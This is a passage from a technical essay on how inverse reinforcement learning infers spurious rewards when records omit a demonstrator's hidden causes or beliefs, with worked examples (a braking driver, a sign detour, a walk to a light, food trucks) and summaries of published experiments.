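- beside the van, pedestrian in the road: −ln 49 ≈ −3.89

The learner no longer infers a penalty on vans, and it correctly infers one for driving on towards a pedestrian. However, it estimates that penalty at 3.89, when the true figure is 100. The estimate would be the same if the true figure were 10 or 1,000, because it depends on the driver's 2 per cent error rate.

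More data would not help much. If the driver followed the soft-optimal model with a reward of −100, she would drive on towards a pedestrian about once in e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) encounters, which is too rare for any record to measure. Ten thousand encounters in which she braked every time would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the reward is below about −8. A hard-optimal learner learns even less, because it infers only that driving on is no better than braking.

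The sign of the reward is enough for a planner that knows whether someone is in the road, because it will brake for pedestrians and drive past empty vans. The missing size matters when the planner is unsure. Suppose its camera gives a 10 per cent chance that a shape behind the van is a person about to step out. Driving on is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 under the true reward, so the car should brake, as it should whenever the chance is above 1 in 101. Under the refitted reward, driving on is worth 0.9 × 3.89 − 0.1 × 3.89 = 3.11, and the planner drives on unless the chance is above one half. The designer has to get the penalty for hitting someone from a source other than the record.

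### Experiments on imitation with unrecorded causes

Several groups have tested what happens when a learner imitates an expert but the learner's data omits the expert's reasons. Nearly all measured how well the resulting policy performed but did not report whether the learner had inferred a dislike of something harmless. Their results therefore bear on the losses in the table above and only indirectly on the 2.51.

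The best-known braking example is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the demonstrations well, but the one with the dashboard in its input learns to brake only when the light is already on, and it drives badly.

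This differs from the van example because the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, so the network has the true cause and still picks up the wrong cue. Masking the dashboard solves the problem, but removing the van from view would not reveal the pedestrian. In both examples, the cue, whether the dashboard light or the parked van, accompanies braking without being the reason for it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause that makes the expert brake and switches on the light.

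To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the cloned policy's input in five standard control tasks (MountainCar, a hopping robot and three Atari games). In the three tasks they plot in the main text, the policies with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better but played worse. They also reproduce driving results by Wang and others from a near-photorealistic video game. Policies given the car's past positions predicted the expert better, but drove 145 units of distance and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 269 units and 3.4 collisions for policies without that history.

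Their remedy is to train a policy that can work from any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by trying different ones in the environment or querying the expert. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. It would not help the car beside the van, because no subset of the recorded inputs contains the pedestrian. All of these experiments measure returns or driving performance, and a cloned policy has no inferred reward to inspect.

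*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the cause is missing from the recorded data. Drones film cars on a highway, but their cameras do not pick up the wind or the horns of surrounding vehicles. In the simplified version, horn and wind are each present with probability one half, independently, and the only recorded variable equals 1 when exactly one of them is present. The driver earns 1 if she accelerates exactly when the horn sounds, and 0 otherwise. She can hear the horn, so she always earns 1. The recorded variable alone carries no information about the horn.

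They then apply IRL and restrict the learner to constant rewards, since a constant reward fits when every recorded action earned 1. All policies tie under a constant reward, and whichever one the learner returns earns 0.5, half of what the expert gets. Because this is a derivation with a reward of known form, it shows that the learner infers indifference.

The conclusion would be the same without this restriction on the rewards. The driver accelerates half the time whatever the value of the recorded variable, so a soft-optimal learner free to choose any reward would infer a gap of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 between the actions. The horn example therefore produces a loss of performance but no spurious aversion. The learner can associate a hidden cause with a place only if the cause is more common there. Pedestrians step out more often beside vans than elsewhere, but the horn sounds equally often in both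 recorded states.

Ruan and colleagues also ran simulations, including one that combined their own reward function with real trajectories from HighD, a drone dataset of German highways. Ordinary IRL and cloning did worst and fell short of the expert. The best results came from a version of IRL that uses a causal diagram to determine which recorded variables the policy may depend on, although it also had the advantage of prior information that the expected reward was monotone. Every simulation measured the true expected reward of the learned policy, not the accuracy of the learned reward.

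Their basic method requires the recorded variables to block every path by which an unrecorded cause connects the action to the reward. The van example fails this condition because the pedestrian directly affects both the braking and the outcome, with no recorded variable in between. A causal diagram would therefore help the designer see that the record is inadequate, but it would not supply the missing information about the pedestrian.

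*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the largest recent test. In one set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that nobody can observe. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the learner instead has a compass that the wind deflects. In the other set, a simulated humanoid walks through a maze during earth tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor instead of the expert's knowledge of its own velocity. The wind and tremors follow a different pattern at test time.

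They compared four imitation methods. Cloning is one. GAIL trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to tell it from the expert. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's own. IQ-Learn fits action values that imply a reward. Each method ran once with everything the learner could observe and once in a causal version that leaves out the misleading sensor. The success rates, in per cent, are given below as ordinary / causal:

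| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, four-legged | 87.6 | 0.0 / 77.9 | 0.0 / 74.1 | 0.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 84.3 |
| Large maze, four-legged | 55.9 | 0.0 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 7.3 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 0.0 / 58.9 |
| Medium maze, humanoid | 33.8 | 5.4 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 24.7 | 2.4 / 19.1 |
| Large maze, humanoid | 7.0 | 5.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 |

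The evidence is strong for the four-legged robot but weak for the humanoid in the large maze, where even the expert succeeds only 7 per cent of the time. The two versions of cloning score 5.0 and 8.0 there, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The causal versions also use a short window of past observations, which may explain part of their advantage. But with GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn, the two versions earned nearly the same returns while the wind and tremors followed the same pattern as in training. A gap appeared only when that pattern changed, which suggests that it comes from the sensor.

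Tagor and colleagues conclude that nobody can diagnose this kind of error during training. The error is slightly easier to detect in the van example, because anyone who measured true returns would see the loss on the first day, but IRL is meant for cases where nobody can measure them.

Some researchers have treated IRL as a remedy for hidden causes. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) lists it among earlier workarounds for cases where the expert and learner have different sensors, but notes that it can be unstable in practice. The idea has some merit when the learner can practise in the environment and the hidden fact lasts. A robot carrying an unknown load can work out the weight from its own movements. Tagor and colleagues cite a proof that policies with memory, trained on their own runs, can eventually match an expert who had private information. A car cannot learn in this way that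 a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van, because nothing in its earlier movements reveals her.

Hidden causes can also come from the driver. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, give fatigue and phone use as examples, since both affect a car's speed and steering over several steps. They look for an earlier state that the hidden cause did not influence and use it to separate the driver's policy from the disturbance. They evaluate the recovered policy by its error and return, so they do not examine the reward either.

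Tagor and colleagues describe one calculation in enough detail to work out the missing reward by hand. A traveller at a junction chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are worth 0.75 and she is indifferent. She takes whichever route she is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The record omits her heading but includes a compass reading. In calm weather the compass shows the route she is facing, and in wind it shows the other route.

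When the compass shows the exposed route, she takes it 3 times in 5. When it shows the sheltered route, she takes that 6 times in 7. A soft-optimal learner would therefore wrongly infer that she prefers the exposed route by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 in the first case and the sheltered route by ln 6 ≈ 1.79 in the second. A planner that maximises the inferred reward follows the compass, and by their figures that policy earns 0.69 in the original weather, slightly less than the traveller's 0.75. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, it earns 0.40, while always taking the sheltered route still earns 0.75. They also prove that reweighting the recorded situations cannot change which policy cloning returns, because the compass is the better guide to her choice in every one of them.

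## Detouring to read a sign

The record left out what the driver braked for, but in the closed cafe example it included a fact that the woman didn't know. A person in her position may go out of her way to learn that fact. The trip then appears to have no purpose under a fully observed model, which assumes she already knew it.

Suppose a traveller stands at a junction. In one move, she can go through either of two doors, which ends the trip, or go to a sign, from which she can only return to the junction. Each move reduces her total reward by 1. One door, equally likely to be the left or the right, has a prize worth 10 behind it, and the other has nothing. The sign shows which door has the prize.

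If she guesses, her expected return is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If she reads the sign first, she makes three moves and is sure of the prize, so her return is 10 − 3 = 7. The sign's value of information is 5, because reading it raises the expected prize from 5 to 10, and the detour's two extra moves subtract 2. If the prize were below 4, she would do better to guess.

Researchers have used puzzles like this for decades to test whether agents can learn to gather information. In the Heaven/Hell problem, which Geffner and Bonet introduced in 1998, an agent starts in one of two worlds with equal probability and can see everything except which world it is in. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (2025) explains that the agent must visit a signpost and remember the direction until it has to turn left or right. A version in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) replaces the signpost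 with a priest at the end of a third corridor. Here, the learner instead knows the behaviour and has to find the reward.

### The value on the sign cell

The record includes the traveller's position and the prize's side, perhaps because the side was already in the map data. When the prize is on the left, she goes from the junction to the sign, back to the junction, and then to the left door. She is therefore at the junction twice in the same recorded state, and she goes to the sign once and to the left door once, so each action has a recorded frequency of 1/2.

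The traveller's belief changed between the two visits, but the recorded state does not include it. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call this problem "history aliasing". They study a training method that scores an agent's situation by the true state alone, and point out that this state does not generally show whether the agent has already collected the information it needs. Being at the junction is worth 7 to the traveller before she has read the sign and 9 afterwards, but a fully observed learner can assign it only one value.

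The traveller's second choice at the junction is always different from her first, so the private shocks that Rawat and Rust describe would not produce the even split, even though it may look like noise.

Now hold the prize and the move costs at their true values and let the learner choose a value for the sign cell, which the traveller collects each time she arrives there. Going to the sign has a recorded frequency of 1/2 and coming back has a frequency of 1. By the round-trip equation, the rewards for the loop must add up to ln ½ + ln 1 = −0.69. The two moves cost 2, so the sign cell has to supply the rest:

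value of the sign cell = 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.31

Its true value is 0. The traveller has no preference about signs, and she would walk straight past this one if she already knew where the prize was.

The figure of 1.31 satisfies the soft-optimal equations. The prize door is worth 9 and is chosen half the time under the model, so the junction's value is 9 + ln 2 = 9.69. Going to the sign is then worth −1 + 1.31 − 1 + 9.69 = 9, the same as the door. The empty door is worth −1 and would be chosen only about once in 44,000 visits to the junction, so its absence from the record makes no difference.

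The learned value depends on what the detour cost her and hardly at all on what she got from it:

| Version of the problem | What reading gains over guessing | Learned value of the sign cell |
|---|---|---|
| Prize 10, moves cost 1 | 3 | 1.31 |
| Prize 100, moves cost 1 | 48 | 1.31 |
| Prize 10, moves cost 2 | 1 | 3.31 |
| Prize 10, moves cost 0.2 | 4.6 | −0.29 |

In the last row, the learner infers a slightly negative reward for the sign, even though she reads it on every trip. A soft-optimal agent wanders more when the penalty for moving is small. With a penalty of 0.2 per move, the model predicts that she would choose the sign 67 per cent of the time even if it carried no reward. She chooses it only 50 per cent of the time, so the learner infers that she dislikes it.

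The sign's learned value depends on the temperature here too. In the original problem, it is 1.79 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.61 at a temperature of 2. If a friend tells her the prize's side before half of her trips, she chooses the sign on only a third of her visits to the junction, and its learned value drops to 2 − ln 3, or 0.90.

### Why a hard-optimal learner needs exactly 2

As with the two treatments, a hard-optimal learner must make both recorded actions at the junction equally good. Taking the prize door directly is worth 9. Going round by the sign and then taking the door is worth 9 − 2 plus the value of the sign cell. These are equal only if the sign cell is worth 2.

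With any value below 2, including the true value of 0, the detour is a mistake, so the learner rejects the reward. With any value above 2, each lap between the junction and the sign yields a net gain, so the best plan is to circle forever, and going to the door is a mistake. At exactly 2, the traveller is indifferent between no laps, one lap and a thousand. The learner has found a reward that is consistent with her behaviour but doesn't predict the single visit she makes to the sign every time.

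Discounting raises the spurious reward needed at the sign cell, because the detour also delays the prize. With a discount factor of 0.95, the sign cell has to be worth 2.83. Unlike in the undiscounted case, this value should also grow with the prize. If the prize were 100, the sign cell would have to be worth 11.60.

### Planning with 1.31

If a planner already knows where the prize is and maximises reward using the soft-optimal learner's value of 1.31 for the sign, it behaves perfectly at the original junction. A lap to the sign subtracts 2 from its reward and adds only 1.31, so it goes directly to the door and collects 9. A designer who tested the reward only at this junction would find nothing wrong.

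Suppose the planner then works in a town where two routes lead to the prize and the longer one passes a sign. It will take the longer route if that adds one move, because 1.31 is more than 1, but not if it adds two. It has nothing to learn from the sign, so it loses 1 each time it takes the longer route.

A worse failure occurs if the agent can stand still. Suppose that staying on the sign costs 1, like any other move, and that the agent collects the cell's value of 1.31 for each step it spends there, a net gain of 0.31 under the learned reward. With no discounting and no deadline, the agent never leaves, and its true score falls by 1 at every step. Two signs in neighbouring cells would trap it in the same way even if it had to keep moving. With a deadline, it would wait on the sign until it had just enough time to fetch the prize. If the cell's value stays at 1.31, discounting makes the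 agent leave for the prize only when the discount factor is below about 0.96.

Potential shaping cannot produce this behaviour, since it adds no net reward around a closed loop, whereas the sign cell adds 1.31 on every lap. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known "bugs" in hand-designed rewards to bonuses that are not based on a potential. A learner that assigns a value to the sign cell has inferred a bonus of this kind.

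The value assigned to the sign's cell does less damage if the planner starts out knowing as little as the traveller did and tracks its own belief. It reads the sign once, because reading is now worth 7 + 1.31, and then goes to the right door. However, it counts the sign's usefulness twice, through the better choice of door and through the value of the cell. If the prize were 3, guessing would truly be worth 0.5 and reading would be worth 0, but the added 1.31 would make the planner read the sign.

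Engineers meet a similar problem when they reward information on purpose. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study agents that explore a new environment before performing a task in it. They found that earlier exploration objectives led agents to gather information irrelevant to the task. Their own objective rewards exploration only for recovering what the task requires. A fixed value on a sign cell, by contrast, gives the same reward whether or not the agent has a use for the sign.

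Agents can learn to explore without such a bonus. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to maximise task reward, and the agents still explored. This exploration disappeared when the agents' memory was removed, or when the environment had no recurring structure to learn from. The traveller's detour also depends on memory, because reading the sign would be pointless if she forgot it on the way back to the junction. A fully observed learner's model of her lacks this memory, because nothing in the recorded state carries over from the sign to the door.

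### Adding a "sign already visited" flag

An obvious repair is to add the missing memory to each recorded state, as a flag that is off until the traveller reaches the sign and on afterwards. The junction then becomes two states. She always goes to the sign when the flag is off and to the prize door when it is on, so her behaviour is now consistent.

The learner is still given which door has the prize, and it still models her as knowing this too. With the flag off, she could have gone straight to the door for 9, but she took a path worth 7 plus the value to her of first visiting the sign. A hard-optimal learner therefore infers that the first visit is worth at least 2 to her. With the flag on, she does not go back, so it infers that further visits are worth at most 2.

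The record sets no upper limit on the first bonus. A bonus of 2, 20 or 2,000 leads to the same behaviour, because she can collect it only once. If the reward could not depend on the flag, the two conditions together would force the value back to exactly 2. When the reward can depend on the flag, the inferred value is determined by the prior or by a learning rule that favours wide margins. Recording more trips would not narrow the range. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, emphasise that several rewards often fit equally well, even with infinite data.

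A soft-optimal learner again needs the demonstrator to make some mistakes. Suppose the traveller slips on 2 per cent of her visits to the junction, either by heading for a door without reading the sign or by going back to a sign she has already read. The learner then gives the first visit to the sign a value of 5.87 and later visits a value of −1.91. If she slips only once in a thousand visits to the junction, the first-visit value rises to 8.91. The true value is 0 throughout, and the learner has measured how rarely she slips.

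The flag removes the trap because the agent can collect the bonus only once, but in other respects the plans get worse. At the original junction, an agent that knows the prize's side now goes to the sign first and earns 7, whereas without the flag it earned 9. With a bonus of 5.87, it will walk up to five extra moves to reach a sign it has not yet visited. In a town where every sign has its own flag, it goes from sign to sign collecting bonuses. The learner predicts the traveller much better than before, but the reward it has inferred is further from hers.

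A timestamp can have the same effect as a flag. The traveller is at the junction at step 0 and again at step 2, so the behaviour is also consistent for a learner that includes the step number, and that learner infers a bonus of at least 2 for being at the sign at step 1. Baisero and Amato note that scoring each state separately at each time would solve their problem in principle, although they expect such scores to be harder to learn. This would give their method well-defined values, but it would not correct a learner's assumption about what the demonstrator knew.

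Some IRL methods learn a memory instead of relying on the designer to supply one. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state as events occur and gives a different reward in each state. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove that their algorithm can recover the true machine, up to a class of equivalent ones, if it is told how the demonstrator's choices depend on a long enough history of events. The guarantee assumes that a reward machine produced the behaviour, which is reasonable for somebody who actually wants to do one thing and then another, such as collecting the post before going to the office. For the traveller, the algorithm would produce a machine with two states that gives a bonus for the first visit to the sign but not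 the second.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) offers another way to reach the same conclusion. In its model, the expert acts on a hidden intention that can change during a trip, and each intention has its own reward. The model could explain the traveller's record with one intention to be at the sign and another to be at the door. That is a reasonable description of her trip in ordinary speech, but a planner would treat being at the sign as something she wanted for its own sake.

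If the designer lets the prize's value vary, another explanation fits. The learner can assign no reward to reading the sign and infer that the prize is worth 10 to someone who has read the sign and 8 or less to someone who has not. The traveller would then seem to dislike winning by luck. If the prize is worth exactly 8 to someone who has not read the sign, this explanation differs from a sign bonus of 2 only by potential shaping, with a potential of 2 for not having read the sign, so her choices would be the same under both.

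### Dropping the prize's side from the record

The opposite repair is to remove the prize's side from the record, since the traveller didn't know it at first. The learner can then no longer assume that she knew it. But she had learned it by the time she chose a door, and the new record omits that too.

Over many trips she now goes from the junction to the sign half the time and to each door a quarter of the time, so the doors look equally good. The loop to the sign has the same frequencies as before, so the sign cell keeps its value of 1.31. Because a lap to the sign loses 0.69, a greedy planner picks a door at random and earns 4 on average, whereas the traveller earned 7.

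The shortfall may surprise the designer, because every door the traveller opened had the prize behind it. A learner that estimates payoffs from the record would assign 10 to either door and predict a return of 9.

Adding the flag to this reduced record makes things worse:

| Who acts, without the prize's side | What happens | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller | Reads the sign, then takes the prize door | 7 |
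| Greedy planner, no flag | Takes a random door | 4 |
| Sampling the learned policy, no flag | Visits the sign once on average, then takes a random door | 2 |
| Greedy planner with the flag | Visits the sign once, then takes a random door | 2 |

The planner with the flag goes to the sign because the learned bonus offsets the penalty for the trip. It cannot store what the sign shows, so it incurs the penalty of 2 and still guesses. Liu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in training, where an agent that cannot yet use information gets little reward from a good exploratory trip and so learns not to make one.

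Correcting the reward would not help these planners. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* warns that a learner with less information than the expert may behave differently even when given the actual reward. Given the sign's true value of 0 and each door's true average of 5, a planner whose state is only its position still picks a door at random and earns 4. It needs a state that can change when it reads the sign.

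### Refitting with the traveller's belief

The traveller's belief is such a state. The record still includes the prize's side, but the model makes her choices depend on the probability she gives to each side. She starts at one half, and reading the sign makes her certain. Like the flag, the belief splits the junction into two situations, but it also gives each door the value it had for her at the time. Before she reads the sign, either door is worth 4. Afterwards, the prize door is worth 9 and the other is worth −1.

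Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build a learner on this principle. Their agent is soft-optimal, but it computes each action's value from its belief, not from the true state. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had used a similar model for a hungry student who walks round a building to see which food truck is parked behind it. Each action lowers the student's reward by 1, and only eating raises it. Baker and colleagues point out that their model can interpret such a detour without giving the student a separate goal of gaining information.

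Before the traveller reads the sign, going to it is worth 7 plus the value of the sign cell, and guessing is worth 4. She goes to the sign, so a hard-optimal learner infers that the cell is worth at least −3. She does not return after reading it, so the cell is worth at most 2. The true value of 0 lies inside this range, so the learner no longer has to reject it. The learner cannot narrow the range further from this record, so it cannot rule out that she likes signs a little or dislikes them.

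The same calculation works for other beliefs. If she gives probability q to the more likely side, guessing is worth 10q − 1, so her detour implies that the sign cell is worth at least 10q − 8. This lower bound is −3 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0.8. Fully observed IRL assumes that she is certain from the start, so q is 1 and the bound is 2, which is the bonus that it infers. A learner infers some spurious reward whenever it assumes that she is more than 80 per cent confident.

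The soft-optimal learner infers −0.26 when it fits one value for the sign cell to both situations. It infers this faint dislike because the traveller never returns to the sign after reading it, whereas a soft-optimal person who puts no value on signs would return 13.5 per cent of the time. If the traveller follows the soft-optimal model herself, she reads the sign first on 92 per cent of trips and sometimes returns to it, and a learner that models her belief recovers the correct value of exactly 0. A fully observed learner given the same trips infers 1.34, almost the same as before, which shows that its error comes from leaving out her belief and not from her consistency.

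Planning with −0.26 is nearly harmless. An agent that knows which side the prize is on goes straight to the door. An agent that does not know the side, but tracks its own belief about it, reads the sign when the prize is above 4.53, compared with the correct threshold of 4.

The refit depends on getting the traveller's starting belief right, and the record does not contain it. Evans and colleagues infer beliefs and preferences together. In one of their examples, a person takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. The route suggests that she likes noodles if she strongly believed the shop was open, but otherwise it gives no information about how much she likes them. The traveller's detour is ambiguous in the same way, because a person who is unsure of the prize's side and indifferent to signs makes the same trip as one who is certain of the side and values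 signs at 2.

The learner must also be given the places from which the sign can be read. If the designer assumes that the traveller could read it from the junction, the model treats her as certain before she sets off, and the learner again infers the bonus of 2.

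## Published experiments on agents that move in order to see

In a close published counterpart to the traveller's detour to the sign, an agent walks to a light to find out its own position. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated this walk in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* and ran two learners on the recorded behaviour. One learner assumed that the agent always knew its position and inferred that the agent liked being on the light's side of the room.

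### The walk to the light

The agent has 50 time steps to reach a target in a flat room. At each step it receives a reading of its position:

reading = true position + σ|x − 5| × noise

Here x is the agent's horizontal position, the light is at x = 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With σ = 0.2, a reading taken five units from the light has a standard deviation of 1, and a reading taken at the light is exact. The target is away from the light, so the agent has to move away from the target to see well enough to reach it.

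Control engineers minimise a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and their name for IRL is inverse optimal control. The agent's cost is

(final position − target)² + Σ [½u² + c(x − 5)²]

where u is the control signal, or how hard the agent pushes at each step. The number c measures a liking for the light. If c is 0, the light matters only for what it reveals. If c is positive, every step spent away from the light adds to the cost. Straub and colleagues added this term to an existing task so that an agent could approach the light for either reason.

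Straub and colleagues then simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with σ = 0.2 and c = 0. The agent walked to the light first and then to the target. Both learners estimated σ, c and the target from the recorded positions. The fully observed baseline, a form of maximum causal entropy IRL, found the target but got σ wrong and attributed the walk to a desire to be on the right-hand side of the room. The other learner, which tracks the agent's beliefs, found the target and came close to the true values of c and σ. The paper presents these results as maps of the room and does not print the baseline's estimate of c, so the experiment shows the direction of the error but not its size.

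### Why needing the light can look like liking it

A smaller version of the problem can be solved by hand. Consider only the horizontal position, with the start at 2, the target at 0 and the light at 5. The agent moves to a turning point x, takes one reading there, and heads for the target using that reading alone. Each planned move costs half its squared length. The reading is off by a standard deviation of σ(5 − x), so the agent misses the target by the same amount, and its expected cost is

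½(x − 2)² + ½x² + σ²(x − 5)²

Now take a second agent that sees its position perfectly but likes the light, and charge it for its distance from the light once, at the turning point. Its cost is

½(x − 2)² + ½x² + c(x − 5)²

The two costs are identical when c = σ². If σ is 1 for the first agent and c is 1 for the second, both walk to 3 before turning back. An agent that neither needs nor likes the light goes straight to the target. A fully observed learner that sees the first agent turn at 3 therefore infers that c is 1, although that agent's c is 0.

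If a planner with a perfect position sensor adopts this cost, it will also walk to 3 before going to the target, using 5 units of effort when the direct route takes 1. It will do the same with the light off, because the learned cost refers to a place in the room and not to the light.

The two agents differ in where they finish. The one that needs the light finishes around the target with a standard deviation of 2, while the one that likes the light always finishes on the target. In general, the turning point gives only the sum c + σ², but the spread of the finishing positions gives σ, and subtracting σ² from the sum gives c.

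The full experiment is more complicated because the agent takes many readings and its movements are noisy too. In Straub and colleagues' simulations, the path alone may reveal little about whether the agent likes the light. An agent that takes its future uncertainty into account when planning goes to the light even if it has no liking for it, and adding that liking barely changes its route, whereas an agent that plans as if its position estimate were exact goes to the light only if it likes it. Agents that skip the light finish with a wider spread around the target.

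### Tracking a belief that nobody recorded

The belief-tracking method starts with trial values for the unknown quantities and uses them to compute how the agent would plan and update its estimate of its position after each reading. The record contains neither the readings nor the estimates, so the method keeps a probability distribution over what the agent believes and revises it after every recorded position. For example, an agent that drifts left of its best route probably thinks it is further right than it is.

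The distribution gives a probability for the agent's next position. Multiplying these probabilities along the walk gives the likelihood of the trial values, and the method adjusts the values to maximise it. The method can distinguish poor sight from clumsy movement because a mistaken belief leads to a run of related errors, which the agent corrects once it gets a good reading.

The baseline has no equivalent step. In its likelihood, the probability of each action depends on the agent's true position, not on its readings. The noise in the readings therefore does not enter the formula, so more data cannot improve the baseline's estimate of σ.

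### The estimates in other settings

Straub and colleagues also tested the light-dark task with 100 other combinations of c and σ, both drawn from between 0.01 and 1, and simulated 50 trajectories for each. The baseline again failed completely to estimate σ, while the belief-tracking method recovered it fairly accurately. But they describe the two methods' estimates of c as "comparable", and the baseline located the target more accurately. They plot these results but give no summary statistics.

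This is hard to reconcile with the first result. One possible reason is that c was never 0 in the larger test, so every agent liked the light at least a little. In the hand-worked version, the baseline returns c + σ² instead of c. With σ at 0.2, it returns 0.54 when c is 0.5, which is only 8 per cent too high, but 0.04 when c is 0, all of which is spurious. This can be only part of the explanation, because the larger test also allowed for agents with poor sight and almost no liking for the light, for which the hand-worked version predicts large errors. The published evidence for a spurious liking therefore rests on the single setting in which c was 0.

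The other four tasks give a broader comparison. For each one, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of values and measured how far each estimate was from the truth, as a fraction of the true value. The median errors when the agent's observations were noisy were:

| Task | Belief-tracking method | Fully observed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
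| Swinging a pendulum upright | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 1.99 means that the estimate was off by about twice the true value. These gaps are large, but they do not measure spurious reward, because each median combines errors in two costs with errors in two kinds of noise. In the reaching task, the baseline's noise estimates were particularly poor. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it normally needs the agent's control signals, which were missing from the record. Straub and colleagues instead gave it estimates worked out from the movements. When they supplied the true signals, its noise estimates were still poor, so the missing signals do not fully explain its errors.

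The belief-tracking method also had an advantage, because the simulated agents planned in the way it assumes. It represents a belief as a single bell-shaped curve, and Straub and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate for beliefs with several peaks. The traveller who thinks the prize is equally likely to be behind either door has a belief with two peaks, so the method would need changes to handle her detour.

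### The student and the food trucks

When an agent is simulated, researchers can check a learner's answer against the agent's true preference. Psychologists have instead compared the learner's answer with what people infer from the same behaviour. In the food-truck study from 2011, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a hungry student walking round a campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. In the most revealing animation, he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

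People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also thought he had set out expecting to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck was not on campus.

The full model reaches the same conclusion by considering combinations of desires and initial beliefs. Each truck has a reward between −20 and 100, in steps of 20, and each action subtracts 1. The main comparison model, TrueBel, is a fully observed learner, which assumes that the student knows where every truck is and heads for the one with the highest reward after subtracting for the walk.

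### One path under both models

The difference between the models is easiest to see on a simplified map, where the Korean truck is five steps from the office, the corner of the building is five steps past the truck, and the far spot is five steps past the corner. K, L and M are the rewards of the three trucks. Eating carries the same penalty at each truck, so we can leave it out.

A student who knows where everything is can get K − 5 by going straight to the Korean truck. He gets K − 15 if he goes to the corner and back first. The detour loses 10 whatever he likes to eat, so no choice of K, L and M can make it optimal.

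The soft-optimal model can still give the detour some probability. Because the detour's total reward is 10 lower, it is e⁻¹⁰ times, or about 1/22,000, as likely as the direct route. This ratio is the same for every set of rewards, so the learner infers the same thing as if the student had gone straight to the Korean truck without looking behind the building.

If the student has to eat somewhere and every reward on the scale is equally likely beforehand, the estimates are about 60 for Korean, 40 for Mexican and 20 for Lebanese. The Mexican estimate is the middle of the scale because a student who knows that truck is absent will behave the same way however much he likes it, so his path gives no information about M. TrueBel uses a slightly different rule for choosing steps, which can break the exact tie between the two paths, but it cannot infer M from the path either.

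Now suppose that the student does not know what is behind the building, and gives probability m to the Mexican truck. As he passes the Korean truck, he can eat there for K. If he walks on to the corner instead, he pays 5 to get there and another 5 to reach whichever truck he then chooses. His later refusal of the Lebanese truck, which was as close to the corner as the Korean one, shows that L is no higher than K. Only the Mexican truck could have made the trip worthwhile, so

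m(M − K) > 10

If he thought the chance of finding the Mexican truck was one half, he must value it at more than 20 above the Korean one. If he thought the chance was one in ten, the difference must be more than 100. Both cases match the ranking people gave, with Mexican first and Lebanese last. A higher chance of finding the Mexican truck is also compatible with more combinations of values for the two trucks, so his path is evidence that he expected to find the Mexican truck as well as that he wanted it.

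TrueBel has no reward for standing at the corner, so it has to treat the ten wasted steps as a mistake. If the designer allowed such a reward, a hard-optimal learner would set it at exactly 10, for the same reason that it gave the sign 2. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a variation that would expose this error. If the building had a window closer to the student, through which he could see the far spot but not reach it, the paper's full model predicts that he would sometimes go to the window instead. A learner that had given the corner a reward of 10 would still predict that he goes to the corner.

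The path is less informative when the far spot turns out to be empty. The student's return then shows that he hoped for something better than Korean food, but he never had the chance to refuse the Lebanese truck. In these animations, neither people nor the full model could tell which of the two absent trucks he preferred.

### How closely the models match people

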